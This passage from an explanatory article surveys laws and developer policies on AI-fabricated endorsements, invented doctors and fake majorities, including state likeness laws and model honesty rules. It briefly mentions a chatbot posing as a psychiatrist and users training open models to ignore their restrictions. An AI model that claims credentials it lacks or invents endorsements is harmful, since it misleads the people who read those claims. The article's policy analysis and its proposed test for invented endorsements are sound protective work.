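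This article could cover authority, consensus and celebrity cues, because it concerns the technique and its consequences. It requires significant harm, which excludes most small deceptions. A fake oncologist who persuades patients to abandon chemotherapy could well meet that requirement, but a fake sleep doctor who sells a harmless capsule for €20 probably would not.

### State and likeness laws

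Some American states have passed narrower laws about synthetic people, licences and likenesses.

| Law | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New York's synthetic performer law, from June 2026 | Advertisers must disclose AI-made performers who resemble no identifiable person | Invented experts in plain text, and whether a disclosed performer's claims are true |
| California's Assembly Bill 489, from January 2026 | AI services may not imply that a licensed health professional is providing their care or advice | A fake doctor who only appears in an advertisement for a capsule |
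| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, from July 2024 | Protects people's names, photographs, voices and likenesses against unauthorised use | Invented doctors, athletes and majorities |

The New York law covers invented people and the Tennessee law covers real ones, but neither does much about fabricated majority support.

Likeness laws also protect the person depicted rather than the audience. A tennis champion can sue over a false endorsement even if the product works and nobody believed the advertisement. But if the champion agrees to endorse a useless capsule, these laws don't protect customers. The person depicted does have a strong reason to act, and can prove more easily than a customer that they never gave permission.

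California's licensing law addresses chatbots like the supposed psychiatrist in the Pennsylvania lawsuit. It targets a specific falsehood that is easy to check, since an AI system holds no medical licence. It does not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice without claiming a medical title.

### Developers' own rules

Developers can act earlier than regulators, before anyone publishes a fabricated endorsement. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and finance. Anthropic's usage policy bans fake reviews. These policies cover some of what the FTC rule leaves unclear, including invented medical experts.

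Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. But the constitution's honesty standard applies to the model's sincere assertions, so persuasive writing that a user requests does not count as lying. This is sensible for a student preparing for a debate, but it also means that a ban on deceiving the user does not by itself protect the customers who will read the user's advertisement.

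A model often cannot verify an endorsement. A seller who pastes in a quotation from Dr Malloway may be quoting a colleague or making her up. Refusing every quotation would obstruct honest advertisers, but the model could leave a marked gap for a quotation that the seller can document instead of inventing one. The restaurant posts in Lu's experiment were similarly limited to claims from a card of facts. Developers could test whether a model invents endorsements by asking it for a thousand "persuasive" advertisements, without mentioning experts or customers, and counting how many contain an endorsement that nobody supplied.

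Such safeguards work only where the developer controls the service. A company can suspend an account that produces hundreds of fake doctors, but it cannot suspend someone who runs a downloaded open model on their own computer. That person can also train the model to ignore its restrictions, or write the false endorsement by hand.
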